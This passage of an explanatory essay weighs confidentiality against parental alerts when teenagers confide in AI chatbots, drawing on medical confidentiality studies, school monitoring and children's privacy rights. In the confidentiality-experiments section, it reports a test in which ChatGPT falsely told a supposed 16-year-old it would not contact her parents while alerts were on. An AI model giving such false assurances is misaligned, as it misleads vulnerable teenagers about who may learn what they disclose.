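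Studies of parental control apps suggest the same but are weaker evidence. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) analysed 736 reviews of these apps by children, and 76% gave the lowest possible rating. Many children felt that the apps were too restrictive and invaded their privacy. Children who are content with such an app rarely review it, so the share of all users who would rate it that low is presumably smaller. *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, the same research group's survey of 215 pairs of parents and teenagers, found that teenagers whose parents used these apps had encountered more risks online, such as harassment. But parents may have installed the apps because their children had already had problems.

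### Experiments on confidentiality

The best evidence on how a promise of confidentiality affects teenagers comes from medicine. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) asked 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment and imagine they were the patient. They randomly assigned each pupil to hear a version in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

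Among pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to tell the doctor about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. The effect on whether they would come back was larger:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Willing to return |
|---|---|
| Promised it without exceptions | 72% |
| Promised it with exceptions | 62% |
| Nothing | 53% |

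Explaining the exceptions put off some pupils, but saying nothing put off more. This suggests that a chatbot company should tell teenagers plainly when it would alert a parent. Some will confide less than they would if it promised complete secrecy, but the company can't honestly make that promise. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were turned on. That answer would mislead most teenagers even if ChatGPT itself sends nothing, because OpenAI might still alert their parents.

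The pupils in the experiment were only imagining an appointment. The effect of alerts on real ChatGPT users could be greater, because a teenager who dislikes its terms can switch to another chatbot in a minute but can't easily change doctors.

Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) asked about a much broader kind of notification in *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*. They surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Of these girls, 47% said they would stop using all the clinics' sexual health services if the clinics had to tell parents that a girl wanted prescription contraceptives. Another 12% said they would give up some services or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Nearly all of the girls who would stop using the services said they would continue having sex.

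People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, and girls who had chosen a confidential clinic probably cared more about privacy than most. More importantly, parents would have learned of every request for contraceptives under the proposed rule, even when the girl was healthy. A chatbot that alerts parents only to serious danger should put off far fewer teenagers. The study is a better guide to what might happen if parents could read everything. Teenagers would probably still have the same problems but stop mentioning them.

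### What schools have learned

Many American schools already use software that scans pupils' documents, emails and searches for signs of danger. It is the closest thing to a chatbot alert that schools have used on a large scale, and it sometimes works. In North Carolina, it flagged the document that led Emma's parents to intervene.

Researchers still know little about how often this monitoring works. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with school staff and others who had used or studied monitoring programs. Staff described at-risk pupils they would otherwise have missed, but the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the programs were or whether they prevented suicides.

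False alarms seem to be common. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the monitoring program Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in the schools of Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them no cause for concern, and more than 200 came from homework. The two-thirds figure is close to the share of false alarms before human review in the hypothetical example, though Gaggle also looked for problems other than suicide risk.

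Pupils also change what they write when they know they are being monitored. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, nearly six in ten pupils at schools with monitoring said they didn't share their true thoughts online because of it. In a school essay, this may only make them more polite. But a pupil who is afraid she might hurt herself needs to tell someone, and if she censors herself, the software can't detect that she is at risk.

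School alerts usually go to staff first, so a counsellor can speak to the pupil before anyone calls home. OpenAI's reviewers have never met the teenager and can't ask a colleague what her father is like.

### Teenagers with the most to lose

One of the characters in the institute's tests, Amara, was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. No alert arrived, which counts as a failure in the test. But if the system had worked as advertised, it might have alerted her father.

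A girl like Amara may not be free to refuse when her father tells her to link their accounts. She can unlink them later, but ChatGPT will notify him, and he may demand to know why. OpenAI could let teenagers report privately that a linked parent isn't safe, and reviewers could then look for another way to help. Reviewers should also check for signs of abuse before alerting a parent. Medical staff and teachers who suspect that a parent is hurting a child generally report it to child protection services, not to that parent.

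If one in twenty of the 1,395 flagged teenagers in the assumed example lived in a dangerous home, unreviewed alerts would reach about 70 such homes. Reviewers who looked only for false alarms might not stop these alerts, since a girl like Amara really is in danger.

LGBTQ teenagers risk a parent learning about their sexuality or gender before they are ready. OpenAI's alerts don't quote the conversation, so they shouldn't reveal this directly. But a father who learns that his son has mentioned self-harm will want to know why, and may take the phone to find out. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 29% of LGBTQ pupils said they or someone they knew had been outed because of school monitoring. Since this includes acquaintances, several pupils could have been describing the same case, and the share who had been outed themselves must be smaller.

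Alerts could deprive teenagers who have nobody else to tell of their only outlet. Suppose the prospect of alerts stops 100 of the 500 teenagers in danger from confiding in the chatbot. The detector would then catch 320 of the other 400. The alerts might save some of those 320, but the 100 who kept quiet would not have a chatbot urging them to call a crisis line. Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how much a parent's response helps, how much a chatbot's advice helps and how many teenagers stop confiding. Nobody has measured any of these for chatbot alerts.

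Some evidence suggests that the number of teenagers who stop confiding would be modest. When Spears and colleagues asked teenagers why they had not told someone close to them about suicidal thoughts, fear of a bad reaction mattered more than not wanting anyone to intervene. Sending alerts only in serious danger and advising parents on how to respond would address some of that fear. But the teenagers in the study were thinking of a person they often confided in, and many would expect a worse reaction from their parents.

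### How doctors and helplines handle it

Doctors and helplines have faced the same conflict for decades, and they usually keep a teenager's confidence unless there is a risk of serious harm. Doctors who treat adolescents commonly explain this before the patient says anything they might have to pass on. Childline, a British helpline, likewise tells children that it may have to act if, for example, someone's life is in immediate danger.

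A chatbot could explain what it will share with a teenager's parents when she first links her account, and again when she starts to confide something serious. It might say, "I won't tell your mum about arguments or crushes. If it looks as though you might be in serious danger, someone at the company may read this and contact her." OpenAI publishes its rules on a help page, but few 14-year-olds will look there before they confide in the chatbot.

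A high threshold for alerting parents protects teenagers' trust but misses some who are in danger. OpenAI and Meta appear to set different thresholds, since OpenAI's rules refer to "serious" concerns, while Meta will alert a parent even when the teenager's meaning is unclear. Meta says it will monitor whether this is the right approach. Other companies could learn from the results if Meta published how many alerts parents considered useful and how many teenagers stopped using Meta AI afterwards.

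Human review helps only if reviewers understand what they are reading. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that American teenagers talk about distress differently from those in the Netherlands or Singapore. "I'm dead" usually means something was funny. Reviewers also need enough time. Golin wants OpenAI to disclose how many conversations its staff review each day and how long they spend on each.

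Another compromise is to let the teenager choose which adult to tell. The best evidence for this is a trial of 448 American teenagers who were in hospital because they were suicidal. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to nominate adults who cared about them, such as relatives, teachers or youth workers. These adults learned about the teenager's treatment and how to offer support, then kept in touch for three months. The programme did little for suicidal thoughts on average. But when King, Arango and colleagues (2019) checked death records 11 to 14 years later, two of the teenagers with nominated adults had died, compared with 13 of the others.

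The difference is striking, but the trial wasn't designed to measure deaths, and the count included deaths from any cause. The nominated adults also had training and weekly support from professionals, whereas a chatbot's alert might reach an aunt who has neither and is busy with something else. The trial still suggests that an adult chosen by a teenager can do a lot of good, and that this adult doesn't have to be a parent.

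OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users aged 18 or over (19 in Korea) choose one person for OpenAI to notify if the user may be suicidal. A 17-year-old, who is more likely than an adult to live with someone she fears, can link her account only to a parent or guardian. Extending the feature to teenagers would help those who won't confide in anyone at home but trust a grandmother or a teacher.

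A teenager might nominate the wrong adult, such as a 22-year-old boyfriend who is the cause of the problem. In the hospital trial, parents had to approve the choices. That would prevent many mistakes, but an abusive father could use the power to keep everyone else away. A company could let teenagers choose a school counsellor or a youth helpline without a parent's approval, and require approval for other adults unless the teenager says that home isn't safe.

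Doctors also usually try to tell a patient before they disclose anything to someone else. A chatbot that is about to trigger an alert could say so and offer the girl a chance to speak to her mother first. Someone at the company would already be reviewing the conversation, so this need not cause much delay. If she tells her mother herself, the disclosure is her choice, and her mother hears it from her rather than from a company. If she says she would run away, or that her father would hurt her, the reviewers learn something they needed to know. They should skip this step when waiting would put her life at risk.

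Emergency services are the last resort. OpenAI has said it is working out when to contact them, such as when someone may be about to die and it can't reach a parent. Meta is building a way to alert them about conversations with Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. A police visit can save a life, but it can also frighten a teenager who only needed someone to talk to, so the threshold for contacting emergency services should be higher than for alerting a parent.

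The effect of an alert depends mostly on how the parent responds. OpenAI advises parents to ask whether the teenager is safe and to listen without judging. A mother who does this may become someone her daughter confides in, but if she confiscates the phone and demands the password, she probably won't hear about the next crisis.

### Children's right to privacy

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives children their own right to privacy. Article 16 protects them from "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with their privacy and correspondence. The convention also protects a child's right to life, requires governments to protect children from abuse, and calls for parental guidance that fits a child's growing abilities. It therefore doesn't forbid a company from alerting a parent to save a child's life, but it requires a good reason for reading a child's messages.

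The UN committee that oversees the convention applied it to technology in *General comment No. 25* (2021). It says digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or without their knowledge, and monitoring by parents should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing abilities. It also says children should not need their parents' consent to use online counselling services. The reason for this exception also applies to many teenagers who confide in a general-purpose chatbot, even though it isn't a counselling service. Some can't ask their parents for help because their parents are causing the problem.

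The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind the American government, and it wouldn't directly bind a private company anyway. OpenAI has voluntarily accepted a similar principle. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that teenagers have "their own privacy rights" and that its parental controls respect them.

By the committee's standard, an emergency alert is fairly easy to justify if the teenager knows about it beforehand and a person has checked it. A weekly list of topics is harder to justify for a 17-year-old than for a 13-year-old, though Meta gives parents the same kind of list for both. Secretly reading a healthy teenager's conversations every night would be very difficult to defend. A mother who has just learned that her 13-year-old daughter plans to meet a stranger has a much better reason to read her daughter's conversations,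 and she can still tell her first.
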